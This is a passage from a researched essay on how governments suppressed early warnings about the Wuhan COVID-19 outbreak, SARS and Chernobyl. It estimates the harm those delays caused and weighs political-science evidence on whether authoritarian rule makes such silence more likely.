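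The commission later explained that it had wanted to prevent accidents with a dangerous virus and to have four government laboratories check one another's results. Chinese law did require approval for work on such viruses, and the risk of accidents is a fair reason to move or destroy samples. It does not justify a ban on publishing a sequence, which is only text and cannot infect anyone. The need for accuracy is a better defence. Peter Daszak, who headed an American research organisation that studies animal viruses, pointed out that in 2003 some Chinese scientists had wrongly blamed SARS on chlamydia bacteria. But by 5 January three government laboratories had each decoded the whole genome, and they still published nothing. Rivalry may have contributed to the delay. People familiar with China CDC told the Associated Press that it promoted staff according to their publications, and one outside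 researcher thought its scientists wanted all the credit.

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, received samples from Wuhan Central Hospital on the day of the national order. His team had sequenced the virus by 5 January. He submitted the sequence to GenBank, where it waited for review, and told the National Health Commission that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the air. His centre recommended precautions in public places. China CDC raised its internal alert level the next day, but it had no authority to warn the public and did not tell many of its own staff.

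The Wall Street Journal reported on 8 January that scientists had found a new coronavirus, and state media confirmed it the next day. A laboratory technician at China CDC learned of the discovery from the newspaper. The virus's sequence remained secret until 11 January, China time, when Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney who was working with Zhang, got Zhang's agreement by telephone and posted it on virological.org. The three government laboratories worked overnight to get their own sequences approved and published them on 12 January.

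Health authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory the same day. A later investigation, the Associated Press' *Toxic*, found that as early as 6 January officials in Beijing had closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus. If that scientist was Zhang, the pressure on him began before the release and cannot have been simply a punishment for it. "We also spoke the truth," Zhang told a reporter later that year, in an article carried by The Japan Times (2020). "But nobody listened to us, and that's really tragic."

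### From Bangkok to Beijing

Foreign laboratories used the sequence at once. On 8 January, airport staff in Thailand had stopped a traveller from Wuhan who had a fever. Supaporn Wacharapluesadee, a scientist in Bangkok, found a new coronavirus in the patient and worked out part of its genome, but could not tell whether it was the virus from Wuhan because China had published nothing to compare it with. When Zhang's sequence appeared, the partial genome matched it completely. Thailand informed WHO that day, and on 13 January WHO announced the first confirmed case outside China.

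This case prompted more action from the Chinese government than Zhang's warning of 5 January had. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a memo that an anonymous source gave the Associated Press, Ma said that the case in Thailand had changed the situation significantly and that clusters of patients suggested human transmission was possible. He called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS and told every region to prepare for a pandemic. He was passing on instructions from Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, and other senior officials, though the memo does not specify them. The commission then sent the provinces 63 pages of guidance, marked not for public disclosure.

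But on 15 January Li Qun, the head of China CDC's emergency centre, told the public on state television that the risk of sustained human transmission was low. The same day, China CDC put him in charge of a group preparing emergency plans for its highest level of alert. Either he believed the risk was low and was planning for the worst, or he was saying what his superiors wanted.

Some experts outside the government defended the delay. Ray Yip, who had run the American disease control agency's office in China, thought that officials "may not have said the right thing, but they were doing the right thing". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, warned that a false alarm can make the public lose trust in health officials. These are good arguments for caution in the first days of January, when there was little evidence. By 14 January, however, the government had enough evidence to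 tell every province to prepare, and Wuhan's residents could have worn masks if it had shared that evidence with them.

WHO's officials were frustrated too, but they also kept their frustration private. In recordings of internal meetings that the Associated Press obtained, WHO's representative in China, Gauden Galea, complained that the Chinese were giving WHO information "15 minutes before it appears" on state television. Publicly WHO praised China, apparently hoping to get more information from it. Another WHO official, Liu Yunguo, had attended medical school in Wuhan. A former classmate there told him that pneumonia patients were flooding the hospitals, and he pressed for more experts to visit the city.

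Former students also helped Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist famous for his work on SARS. The government sent him to Wuhan with a new team of experts, and what his students there told him made him doubt city officials' optimism. By 19 January the team was convinced that the virus had become established, and told senior officials in Beijing. On the evening of 20 January, Zhong announced on national television that the virus was passing from person to person. Xi made his first public comments on the outbreak the same day, and the government locked Wuhan down on 23 January.

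### Li's death and the inquiry

By then Li was in intensive care. He had described his warning and punishment on Weibo, and later announced there that he had COVID-19. He died in the early hours of 7 February, and the grief and anger online were enormous. Dali Yang thinks the anger had been growing since 20 January, when people learned that the disease was contagious. They were now shut in their homes and afraid, and knew that the police had punished a doctor who could have told them weeks earlier.

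The National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption body, announced an inquiry that day and published its findings on 19 March. It accepted that Li had meant to protect his colleagues and that his messages had helped draw attention to the disease. It called the reprimand "inappropriate" and the procedure irregular. One officer, Hu, had signed for a colleague who was not in the room. Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020) reports that the police withdrew the reprimand that night, apologised to Li's family, and gave Hu a warning and the station's deputy chief a demerit.

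Chinese police rarely apologise for silencing someone, but the inquiry conceded very little. It held that the police had been right to investigate Li, because the law controlled who could release news of an epidemic and nobody had verified what he wrote. A doctor who did the same after the inquiry would still have been breaking the rules. The recommendations concerned a single police station, and did not cover the health commission, which had threatened to investigate leaks, or the hospital officials who had asked Li to confess three days before the police did.

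The state news agency published an interview with the commission alongside the findings. China Media Project (2020), a research group that studies Chinese journalism, thought the interview was more revealing than the findings. In it, the commission accused "hostile forces" of portraying Li as a hero who opposed the system, and stressed that he was a party member. The health ministry had already included him in a list of model medical workers. The party could honour Li as a dedicated doctor who had died in the epidemic, but would not let him become a symbol of the right to warn people without permission.

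### Was Li a whistleblower?

Newspapers around the world called Li a whistleblower, a word that usually means an insider who deliberately exposes wrongdoing or danger to people who can do something about it. His messages of 30 December do not fit that definition well, because he accused no one, wrote to a private group, and asked its members to keep the news to themselves. Jiang Yanyong, by contrast, had signed his statement about SARS and sent it to two television stations.

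The word better fits what Li did after the reprimand. He told the public about an official abuse when he described on Weibo, under his own name and after a written warning, how the police had treated him. The word also fits the person who leaked the health commission's notices, though nobody knows who that was or what they hoped to achieve.

Ai said she was not a whistleblower but "the one who distributed the whistles", because others had spread the report she circled. Her description is accurate, since she had reported the result to her hospital first and then shared it as doctors share any interesting case. She regretted having obeyed the hospital, and said that if she had known what was coming she would have told everyone she could. In February she met one of the hospital's leaders, hoping for an apology, but did not dare to ask for one.

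### Keeping Ai's interview alive

*People* belongs to the publishing group of the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. An analyst quoted by ChinaTalk thought the magazine could print the interview because it did not directly criticise the central government, and because Wuhan's censors had no power over a national publication. But the interview appeared in the week of 10 March, when Xi made his first visit to Wuhan since the outbreak began and the official media were celebrating his leadership. Censors soon began deleting it everywhere. They had already removed Caixin's investigation of the December sequences, according to Global Voices' *China censors report of how authorities hid COVID-19 genome sequence test result* (2020).

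Readers reposted the interview in forms that automatic filters would not recognise. Hong Kong Free Press describes versions in Korean, in the Roman alphabet and as QR codes. One reader converted it into the four-digit numbers that Chinese telegraph operators once used for each character. Others used emoji, Morse code, Braille and an ancient script that few people can read. Some of these versions served more as protest than as a way to spread the text. But readers could use a translation program to turn the Korean version back into readable Chinese, and volunteers' English translations put the text beyond the censors' reach. The interview is now one of the fullest accounts of those weeks by anyone who worked in a Wuhan hospital.

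### Who was responsible for the silence?

The Chinese government's white paper of June 2020, as summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*, starts with Zhang Jixian's report. It then covers the city's public statement of 31 December, which advised people to wear masks in public places, and the sharing of the genome with WHO. These events all happened, but Ai's hospital was refusing its staff isolation gowns that month for fear of causing panic, and the government laboratories released their sequences only after Zhang Yongzhen had released his. In February 2020 Xi acknowledged that the response had been confused in some places, but he presented this as a matter of weak links that the state would repair.

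Dali Yang gives a different explanation in *Wuhan* (2024), a book based on interviews, internal documents and Chinese news reports, many of which censors have since deleted or altered. Yang argues that the authorities had most of the facts they needed. When officials met in Wuhan on New Year's Eve, they had clinical reports and several genetic sequences. But bad news could damage an official's career, so officials and hospital managers preferred not to report it to their superiors. In what Yang calls an "organizational climate of silence", nobody challenged the experts' assumption that the disease came only from the market. National experts who visited Wuhan depended on local colleagues for information, and were reassured by case numbers that the narrow case definition had helped keep low.

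Michael Swaine (2020), an American specialist on China, judges the central government less harshly than Yang does. He writes that it generally followed its own emergency procedures, with the major exception of the early reporting of the virus. Yang's criticism is mostly about that exception, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Yang also recognises that Chinese scientists identified the virus quickly and that Wuhan's health authorities mounted a substantial response.

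Reviewers have found gaps in the book. Cheng (2026), in a review also titled *Wuhan*, praises its evidence but thinks it concentrates on officials and neglects how ordinary people shared information and what they felt. The efforts to save Ai's interview are an example of such sharing. Ran (2024), in another review titled *Wuhan*, asks why the health system was still so fragmented after Xi had spent years centralising power.

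Fragmentation explains the events of December well, when a city kept an outbreak from the national agency that was supposed to detect it, but it explains less of what followed. A national ministry issued the order of 3 January and also decided to prepare the provinces in secret on 14 January. Ran suggests that the country's leaders may have kept the system fragmented on purpose, because fragmentation obscures who is to blame when something goes wrong. On 19 January the National Health Commission said that local authorities bore the main responsibility for the outbreak. About a week later Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state media that as a local official he could release information only after higher authorities had authorised it.

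## How much harm did the delays do?

Each disaster would have hurt some people even if officials had immediately announced everything they knew. At Chernobyl, 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed radiation sickness, according to *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), a report by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation. They received their doses at the plant, so a prompt announcement to the public would not have protected them. To measure the harm from the silence, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if people had known and acted sooner.

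### Iodine in milk

The main avoidable harm from Chernobyl was thyroid cancer in people who were children in 1986. The reactor released large amounts of iodine-131, a form of iodine that loses half its radioactivity every eight days. It settled on grass that cows ate and passed into their milk. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, absorbs radioactive iodine as readily as ordinary iodine. Children's thyroids are smaller than adults', so the same amount of iodine-131 gives them a higher dose, and children also consume more dairy products.

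Ordinary iodine, taken as tablets or drops, can fill the thyroid so that it absorbs little radioactive iodine. *Pediatric Exposures to Ionizing Radiation* explains that the iodine protects much better if people take it within three or four hours of exposure, and that the protection lasts about a day. The other measure is to stop children drinking fresh milk. The ban can be short because less than 1% of the iodine-131 is left after eight weeks. But families and dairies can take these measures only if someone tells them about the danger.

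Soviet authorities reportedly gave iodine to nearly 5.5 million people. When medical investigators later questioned residents of the most contaminated areas, only 25% said they had taken it and 66% said they had not. They were recalling events at least four years earlier, but Mettler, Royal and colleagues concluded in *Administration of stable iodine to the population* that the iodine would make little difference to estimates of the population's total dose. UNSCEAR attributed the high doses in children to contaminated milk and "the lack of prompt countermeasures". Secrecy only partly explains that lack, since local officials were also waiting for orders from Moscow.

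### Counting the cancers

UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (2018) counts 19,233 cases of thyroid cancer between 1991 and 2015 among people in Belarus, Ukraine and the four most contaminated regions of Russia who were under 18 at the time of the accident. Many would have developed the disease anyway, since it becomes more common with age. Doctors also found more cases because they were looking more carefully and with better equipment. No test can reliably show whether radiation caused a particular tumour, so UNSCEAR used the doses people received to estimate the share of cases due to radiation.

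Studies of exposed children in Ukraine and Belarus had found that each gray, a unit of absorbed radiation, added about twice the normal rate of thyroid cancer. Children in the contaminated areas whom the authorities did not evacuate received 0.17 gray on average. That would add 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 of the normal rate, so for every 1.34 cancers, radiation caused 0.34:

0.34 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 0.25

For evacuated children, who received about 0.9 gray, the same method gives a share of about 0.6.

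A quarter of 19,233 is about 4,800 cancers. UNSCEAR's range for the share extends at least from 7% to 50%, or from about 1,300 to 9,600 cases. The central figure may be too high, because the average dose comes from the contaminated areas while the count covers all of Belarus and Ukraine, though the share was probably larger in the early years. By 2005, UNSCEAR knew of only 15 deaths among the first 6,848 cases.

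The youngest children suffered most. In a study of contaminated parts of Russia that UNSCEAR reviewed, researchers attributed about 60% of thyroid cancers to radiation among people who were four or younger at the time of the accident, but under 3% among those who were 10 to 17. Dose also mattered a great deal. When doctors screened 13,127 people who had been children in the most contaminated part of Ukraine, they found 45 thyroid cancers, compared with 11.2 expected without radiation, according to Dialogue Earth's *Higher thyroid cancer rate from Chernobyl confirmed*.

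### Poland's iodine

Poland shows what a government could do with little notice. Its monitoring stations detected the radioactivity on the night of 27–28 April. Nauman and Wolff's *Iodide Prophylaxis in Poland After the Chernobyl Reactor Accident* describes how a government commission, lacking reliable information from the Soviet Union, planned for the worst case. At noon on 29 April the health minister ordered pharmacies to prepare an iodine solution, and three hours later the commission gave the order to distribute it. The media announced the programme and appealed for volunteers to help in the villages.

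Within four days, about 10.5 million children, or 95% of the total, had taken iodine. Some parents had not waited, and about 6% of children had already swallowed diluted tincture of iodine from the pharmacy. The Polish government also banned farmers from feeding cows on fresh grass and supplied powdered milk for children under four. Poland was also a one-party state, and Nauman and Wolff think its centralised government helped it move quickly, as did a stock of iodine large enough for 90 million doses.

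They calculated how much these measures reduced children's thyroid doses in the 11 provinces with the highest exposure:

| Day the child took iodine | Reduction from iodine | Reduction including milk and vegetable restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | 40% | 70% |
| 30 April | 25% | 55% |
| 1 May | 12% | 42% |
| 2 May | 8% | 38% |

The last column assumes that families followed the food restrictions fully. Nauman and Wolff used the same calculation to estimate that a prompt Soviet warning could have raised the protection from iodine to 53% with an extra 24 hours, or 67% with 48. This is the most direct estimate of the harm caused by the Soviet silence, but it covers radiation doses in Poland, not cancers.

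Polish children had also faced much less radiation to begin with. In the 12 most contaminated provinces, the projected average dose for infants was at most 68 millisieverts, although some local hot spots were six to ten times worse than their surroundings. For iodine-131 in the thyroid, 68 millisieverts is equivalent to 0.068 gray. That is well under half the average for Soviet children who stayed in the contaminated areas and about a thirteenth of the average for those evacuated. Poland would probably have had far fewer cancers than its neighbours even if it had done nothing.

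The evidence that the iodine prevented cancer is correspondingly weak. Nauman and Wolff reported no childhood thyroid cancers in their study group, but they had followed it for only about four years, too short a time for many cancers to appear. *The Impact of Iodine Concentration Disorders on Health and Cancer* notes that thyroid cancer became more common among Polish adults between 1987 and 1997, especially among women over 40. This is only weak evidence against the programme, which was aimed at children. A systematic review by Pfinder (2016) found only low- to very low-quality evidence that iodine after a nuclear accident reduces children's risk of thyroid cancer.

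Poland also had the advantage of distance. *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies* estimates that if the accident had happened in Poland, iodine tablets handed out so late would have blocked almost none of the radioactive iodine. Families in Pripyat would have needed tablets at home before the explosion. The authorities had more time to restrict milk, because most of the dose came from food over the following weeks. Restrictions could therefore have protected Soviet children even where tablets arrived too late.

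Polish children aged one to four in the treated provinces received radiation doses 40% to 62% lower on average, depending on when they took the iodine. If Soviet measures had done as well, and cancers fell in proportion to dose, about 1,900 to 3,000 of the 4,800 cancers would not have occurred. UNSCEAR's uncertainty about the share of cancers caused by radiation widens the range to between 500 and 6,000. Even this range is rough, because it assumes that the Soviet Union could have matched Poland's stocks and organisation, and because some Soviet children did receive iodine.

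Acting on a false alarm would have done little harm by comparison. Nauman and Wolff estimated that 0.2% of the people they studied had medically significant reactions to the iodine. Two adults with lung disease needed hospital treatment after taking it despite knowing they were sensitive to iodine.

### From Guangdong to the Metropole Hotel

Liu Jianlun, a 64-year-old doctor and professor of medicine, carried SARS from Guangdong to Hong Kong. On 21 February 2003 he checked into a ninth-floor room at the Metropole Hotel and unwittingly started the global epidemic, according to Kalagas in *Healthy mind, healthy body*.

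If Guangdong had shared its "top secret" report of late January with Hong Kong's health officials, those officials could have told hospitals to isolate pneumonia patients who had come from the province. It is less clear that openness would have kept Liu at home. Guangdong had announced its 305 cases ten days before his trip, and as a doctor in the province he was more likely than most people to know about the disease. Stricter precautions in Guangdong's hospitals in January might have helped more, by reducing the number of infected doctors who could travel.

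WHO's final count of SARS cases includes 2,769 cases and 425 deaths outside mainland China. Keeping the disease from crossing the border could have prevented at most these cases and deaths, but the figures do not show how many people an earlier announcement would have saved. Within China, the clearest harm from secrecy was in hospitals such as No. 301 in Beijing, where doctors did not recognise the disease.

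*Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021) cites an estimate that SARS cost the world economy US$40–54 billion, which likewise covers the whole epidemic and not just the delay. The article also reports that China took about four months to mobilise nationally after the first SARS cases, but less than one month after the first COVID-19 cases. Yet COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people. The damage a delay does depends less on its length than on how fast the disease is spreading at the time.

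### What could a week have changed in Wuhan?

Shengjie Lai and colleagues modelled the effect of earlier action against COVID-19 in a study that *Nature* published in 2020. An early version, described in the University of Southampton's *Early and combined interventions crucial in tackling Covid-19 spread in China* (2020), estimated that China had 114,325 cases by the end of February. In the model, introducing controls one week earlier would have reduced that number by 66%, two weeks earlier by 86%, and three weeks earlier by 95%. Introducing them one, two or three weeks later would have multiplied it by 3, 7 or 18, respectively.

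Lai's team simulated how people in each city caught the virus, became infectious and then recovered or went into isolation. They used mobile phone data to estimate how much people had reduced their travel and contacts, and records of how quickly doctors confirmed cases to estimate how long patients could infect others before isolation. They then reran the simulation with the controls starting on different dates. Finding and isolating patients early made the most difference, and bans on travel between cities made the least, because the virus had already spread beyond Hubei province when the bans began.

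A simple example produces almost the same percentages. Suppose an outbreak has infected 100 people and the total triples every week (doubling about every four and a half days). After three weeks the total is 100 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,700, and controls then stop the outbreak completely.

| Controls start | Total infected | Reduction | Reduction in the Southampton model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three weeks | 2,700 | – | – |
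| One week earlier | 900 | 67% | 66% |
| Two weeks earlier | 300 | 89% | 86% |
| Three weeks earlier | 100 | 96% | 95% |

The last week matters most because 1,800 of the 2,700 infections happen then. The percentages would be the same whether the outbreak had started with ten people or ten thousand, but they do depend on how fast the infection was growing and on the controls stopping it. *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days* supports both assumptions with a separate model. It estimates that each patient infected 3.15 others on average before 23 January 2020, but only 0.04 once the controls were almost fully in place.

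The Southampton model has known weaknesses. A Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health review, *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, points out that it assumes patients infect nobody after doctors detect them, which may exaggerate the benefit of detection. The model also implies that China found more than half of all its cases, so the true epidemic may have been considerably larger. Rowland Kao, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, added that phone data may misrepresent older people, who use mobile phones less and are more likely to become severely ill.

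Kao's colleague Mark Woolhouse made a broader objection in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint on the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, arguing that earlier controls are better "if and only if" the sole aim is to keep the first wave small. A fuller analysis would count the social and economic costs of lockdowns and what the virus did afterwards. This is a strong objection to using the model to guide policy, but it does not weaken the estimate of how many early cases a week's delay added.

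Hong Kong Free Press (2020) presented the 95% as cases that China might have prevented by acting on the warnings of silenced whistleblowers. This overstates what the warnings could have achieved. To get the 95% reduction, the government would have had to impose controls on this scale on 2 January, three weeks before the Wuhan lockdown, when it knew of only a few dozen patients.

The one-week figure fits the known facts much better. One week before the lockdown was 16 January, two days after the head of the National Health Commission privately told every province to prepare for a pandemic. If the government had acted openly and fully then, China would have had about 75,000 fewer cases by the end of February, according to the model.

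None of this shows whether anyone could have prevented the pandemic. The model covers only mainland China, up to the end of April 2020. Even a 95% reduction would have left about 5,700 cases, and an infected traveller had reached Thailand by 8 January. If infections triple every week in a country without controls, they grow twentyfold in less than three weeks, which is enough to offset a 95% reduction. Multiplying the world's 22.1 million excess deaths by 66% or 95% would therefore not give the number caused by China's silence. But with fewer infected travellers, more chains of infection abroad might have died out by chance, and other countries would have had longer to prepare.

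### Acting on a warning

All these estimates assume that people would have acted on an earlier warning. Nauman and Wolff's figures for an extra 24 or 48 hours assume that Poland would have started its programme that much sooner. It probably would have, since it started within about a day and a half of detecting the radioactivity. The assumption is less safe for the Soviet Union, where the party hesitated when civil defence officials urged a quick evacuation.

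It is also doubtful for Wuhan, since Zhang Yongzhen's warning of 5 January was not enough to make the National Health Commission mobilise the provinces. Several democracies also responded slowly in early 2020 to an outbreak they had known about for weeks. Without travel controls, a public warning might even have backfired, because frightened residents might have left the city sooner. *Modelling the effects of Wuhan's lockdown during COVID-19, China* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) treated the number of people who left between 20 and 26 January as one of two key factors in how many cases other regions had.

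The 66% is therefore the harm from acting a week late. If officials would have spent part of that week deciding what to do even without the silence, the silence itself did less harm than that.

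## Is it dictatorship that buries warnings, or would any government do so?

Chernobyl, SARS and the Wuhan outbreak all happened under one-party governments, so these cases alone cannot show that one-party rule caused the silence. Officials everywhere dislike bad news about themselves. Dictatorship could still make the problem worse, either by keeping rulers ignorant or by letting them keep quiet about what they know.

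### Fear and ignorance

Dictators can make people praise them but cannot tell whether the praise is sincere. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) gave the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who accepted every prize for lyre playing that Greek cities sent him and decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe argued that the more a ruler threatens people, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, and the less he knows, so the most powerful dictators would have the most reason to be afraid.

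Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, tested this reasoning with a mathematical model. A ruler is popular with probability *p*. If he is popular, people always show support in public. If he is not, they show it anyway with probability *q*, which rises with repression. When a crowd cheers, the chance that the ruler really is popular is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

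Suppose *p* is 0.4. Cheering raises the estimated chance that the ruler is popular to 0.87 under a mild regime with a *q* of 0.1, but only to 0.45 under a harsh one with a *q* of 0.8. The ruler's opponents make the same calculation. If they challenge him whenever they see more than a 30% chance that he is unpopular, they will challenge only the harsh ruler.

A harsh ruler can call out the security forces, which may waste money, or trust the crowd, which may be fatal. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. The crowd jeered him, to his evident shock, and within four days he was dead. In the model, however, a very repressive state already has its security forces ready, so calling them out costs little and the ruler can do so whether or not he needs to. Repression keeps him ignorant but also protects him from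 some of the consequences, so he may reasonably accept the ignorance.

Gehlbach and colleagues modelled popularity, but the formula also applies to a reassuring report about a reactor. If a plant's director would call the reactor intact whatever its condition, *q* is 1 and the report does not change the odds that it is intact. Leaders who understand this can send their own inspectors, but not to every plant and hospital, and they do not know which one to inspect until something goes wrong.

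Wintrobe's argument helps explain the Politburo's ignorance on the first morning after Chernobyl, but it cannot explain the secrecy of May 1986 or mid-January 2020, when leaders knew about the danger and chose not to tell the public.

### Why a dictator might want newspapers

Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, treat press freedom as a trade-off for the ruler. In their model, a ruler gains when officials govern well but cannot see how hard they are working. When a policy fails, officials can blame bad luck, and the colleagues who are supposed to check on them may help them cover up. A freer press lets the ruler find out who was at fault and reward or punish officials. But the public may also learn from the press that the ruler is incompetent, and may then revolt. The ruler therefore allows press freedom only as long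 as the gain from better officials outweighs the added risk of revolt.

A ruler with oil has less use for a press that exposes lazy officials, because the oil revenue arrives anyway. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin tested this prediction with data on many countries over time, allowing for fixed differences between countries. They found less press freedom where oil wealth was greater, and the effect was strongest in non-democracies. The Soviet Union, a major oil exporter with a tightly controlled press, fits the pattern. The timing of *glasnost* also fits, since oil prices collapsed in 1986, but too much else changed in those years for this to count as a test.

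If the model is right, a dictator should tolerate reports about local failures more readily than reports about his own. Kovalevska's article and Ai Fen's interview, which both dealt with local failures, did get into print. But nobody can tell in advance how far up the blame for a disaster will go. A story about a local reactor can turn into one about a central ministry's design, so journalists and editors have good reason not to start an inquiry.

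### Officials who hide things from one another

Even a ruler who wants the facts must get them through officials with interests of their own. Political scientists use the term "fragmented authoritarianism" for the way Chinese ministries, provinces and the army bargain with one another below the top leadership. In the Institute of Medicine's volume on SARS, Yanzhong Huang applied the idea to health. Beijing's city government controlled its health bureau's staff and budget, so the health ministry's instructions to the bureau were little more than advice. Only the national disease control centre could legally hold virus samples, and researchers from other institutes came back from Guangdong without any. Lower-level officials also passed difficult decisions upwards to avoid responsibility, which left the leaders with more problems than they could handle.

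Federal democracies are fragmented too, but Huang argues that citizens' groups in a democracy can check on officials and complain, so superiors do not depend entirely on what their subordinates tell them. In China, lower officials could fool higher ones more easily.

Researchers can rarely measure how much officials leave out, because a report that nobody sends leaves no record at the top. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) gets round this problem by using e-mails leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, the level of government between county and province. The department monitored online complaints and summarised them in regular reports. It sent some reports to the province and kept others within the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare what officials knew with what they passed on. The reports from January to November 2014 contained 1,412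 different complaints.

| Subject of the complaint | Complaints | Sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture itself | 78 | 17 (22%) |
| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to the prefecture's leaders | 187 | 71 (38%) |
| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 (50%) |
| All complaints, including those not about wrongdoing | 1,412 | 590 (42%) |

A county counted as having ties if at least two of the prefecture's 14 top leaders had been born or worked there. Pan and Chen then adjusted for other possible reasons to withhold a complaint, such as its tone, the number of people affected and whether the province had any power to act. Complaints against the prefecture were still 21 percentage points less likely to reach the province than others. The evidence of favouritism between counties is weaker. The difference is 11 points, and after the adjustments it is significant only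 at the loosest conventional threshold. Complaints that affected more than one household were 46 points less likely to reach the province than those about a single household, which is the opposite of what a superior looking for serious problems would want.

The department hid these complaints mostly by leaving them out of its reports. It could delete posts only from websites that the prefecture ran, and most of the complaints were on other sites, where anyone could read them, including provincial officials. But those officials relied on the reports. Leaving complaints out was also safer than forging reports, because the department was still sending regular reports of real complaints. The prefecture's leaders decided whether the head of the department was promoted, so the department had more reason to please them than to inform the province.

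This evidence comes from one prefecture, and Pan and Chen could not see telephone calls or conversations. They checked whether the prefecture was unusual and found that local leaders had similar reasons to want promotion in 45 of 54 randomly chosen prefectures. *Encouraged to Cheat* likewise explains the under-reporting of COVID-19 deaths in Russia's regions by federal incentives and local officials' career concerns. But nobody has a matching set of e-mails from a democracy, so Pan and Chen's study cannot show that elected local governments filter less. It does show how a ruler can remain uninformed even about what people are saying openly.

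### Growth figures and death counts

Researchers can address that question by comparing countries, as long as they have a measure that governments cannot easily falsify. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2021) uses satellite measurements of light at night, which generally increases as economies grow. Across 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, the same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

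The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many differences in economic structure and development, which might have mattered if autocracies' economies grew in ways that gave off less light. It was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints, which an innocent explanation would not predict. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he added that autocracies tend not to inflate their trade figures, which third parties can check. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government spending, which third parties can't check in the same way, so these governments seem to lie where they are less likely to be caught.

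By official counts, democracies had much higher death rates from COVID-19 than autocracies, and some researchers took this as evidence of an "autocratic advantage". Others compared the official counts with excess mortality, the measure WHO used for its worldwide estimate. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, concluded that the gap was basically due to under-reporting in autocracies. A study of 78 countries, described in The Conversation's *Stronger democracies have seen fewer excess deaths during COVID*, found that stronger democracies had fewer excess deaths on average, though there were exceptions.

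A large gap between excess and reported deaths does not prove that a government lied. Counting deaths from a new disease takes tests, doctors and registrars, and an honest government without them will miss many. Knutsen and Kolvani therefore studied the state's administrative capacity alongside democracy, and argue that the two work best together, both in preventing deaths and in reporting them honestly. Excess mortality is also less reliable than satellite data, because for countries that do not publish complete death records it is a model's estimate.

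### Windscale, Seattle and New York

On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale, in north-west England, found a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. The fire released iodine-131 over the surrounding farmland. Within days the authorities had told the public and banned the sale of milk from an area of about 500 square kilometres. A tank of nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals 11 days before the fire, but the Soviet Union did not admit this until 1989.

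The British government was much less open about why the fire had happened. A committee under the physicist William Penney reported to the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, before the end of October. Macmillan was seeking closer nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared that the report would help opponents of it in Washington. He published a shorter account, which put part of the blame on the operators' judgement, and withheld the full report, which became public only in January 1988. Less than two years after the Chernobyl accident, Soviet experts had confirmed to foreign colleagues that the plant's control rods could raise the reactor's power. Macmillan's account did admit to failures of instruments and organisation, so Britain concealed less than the Soviet Union had. Still, an elected government had kept the full accident report from its voters for three decades, mainly for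 diplomatic reasons.

In the Seattle case, officials obstructed a warning, apparently without meaning to hide anything. Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist, worked on a research project that was already collecting nasal swabs from people with flu symptoms. In early 2020 the team wanted to test the swabs for the new coronavirus. Sheri Fink and Mike Baker reported in the *New York Times* in March that federal officials had refused permission because the laboratory lacked certification for clinical tests and the participants had agreed only to research. On 25 February the team began testing anyway. It soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently, and told local health officials. Regulators then ordered the team to stop.

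The American order resembles the Chinese instructions of early January to stop testing samples from Wuhan, and officials in both countries could cite real rules. But the American order did not stop the news from getting out. Within days Trevor Bedford, a biologist on the project, published an analysis of the teenager's virus and warned that it had probably been spreading in the state for weeks. Chu gave her account to a national newspaper and kept her job, while the Chinese authorities closed Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory.

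New York State is a closer match for the false death counts. Its published figure for nursing-home deaths from COVID-19 left out residents who had died in hospital. In January 2021 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that the undercount might be as high as 50%, and on the same day the health department released figures that added thousands of deaths. Voters had elected James separately from the governor, who could not dismiss her. No official in Wuhan had that kind of independence from the city's leaders.

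### Do authoritarian governments respond better?

Arguments for authoritarian government usually concern how it handles a disaster after the truth is out. In an essay soon after the SARS epidemic, John Clark argued that such governments may handle emergencies better than democracies. Singapore confined people at home with electronic anklets and made them appear before video cameras several times a day. China announced that anyone who spread SARS intentionally could face the death penalty. In Toronto, officials asked 1,500 students to stay at home, but several went to a shopping centre.

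COVID-19 strengthened this argument. After locking down Wuhan in early 2020, China confined hundreds of millions of people, moved patients with mild symptoms from their homes to makeshift hospitals, and sent more than 40,000 medical staff to Hubei. Few democracies could have imposed the same measures so quickly. By mid-March China was reporting very few local infections, while cases were rising steeply in Europe and the United States. China's death figures may be too low, but officials could hardly have hidden a large, continuing epidemic while the country was reopening.

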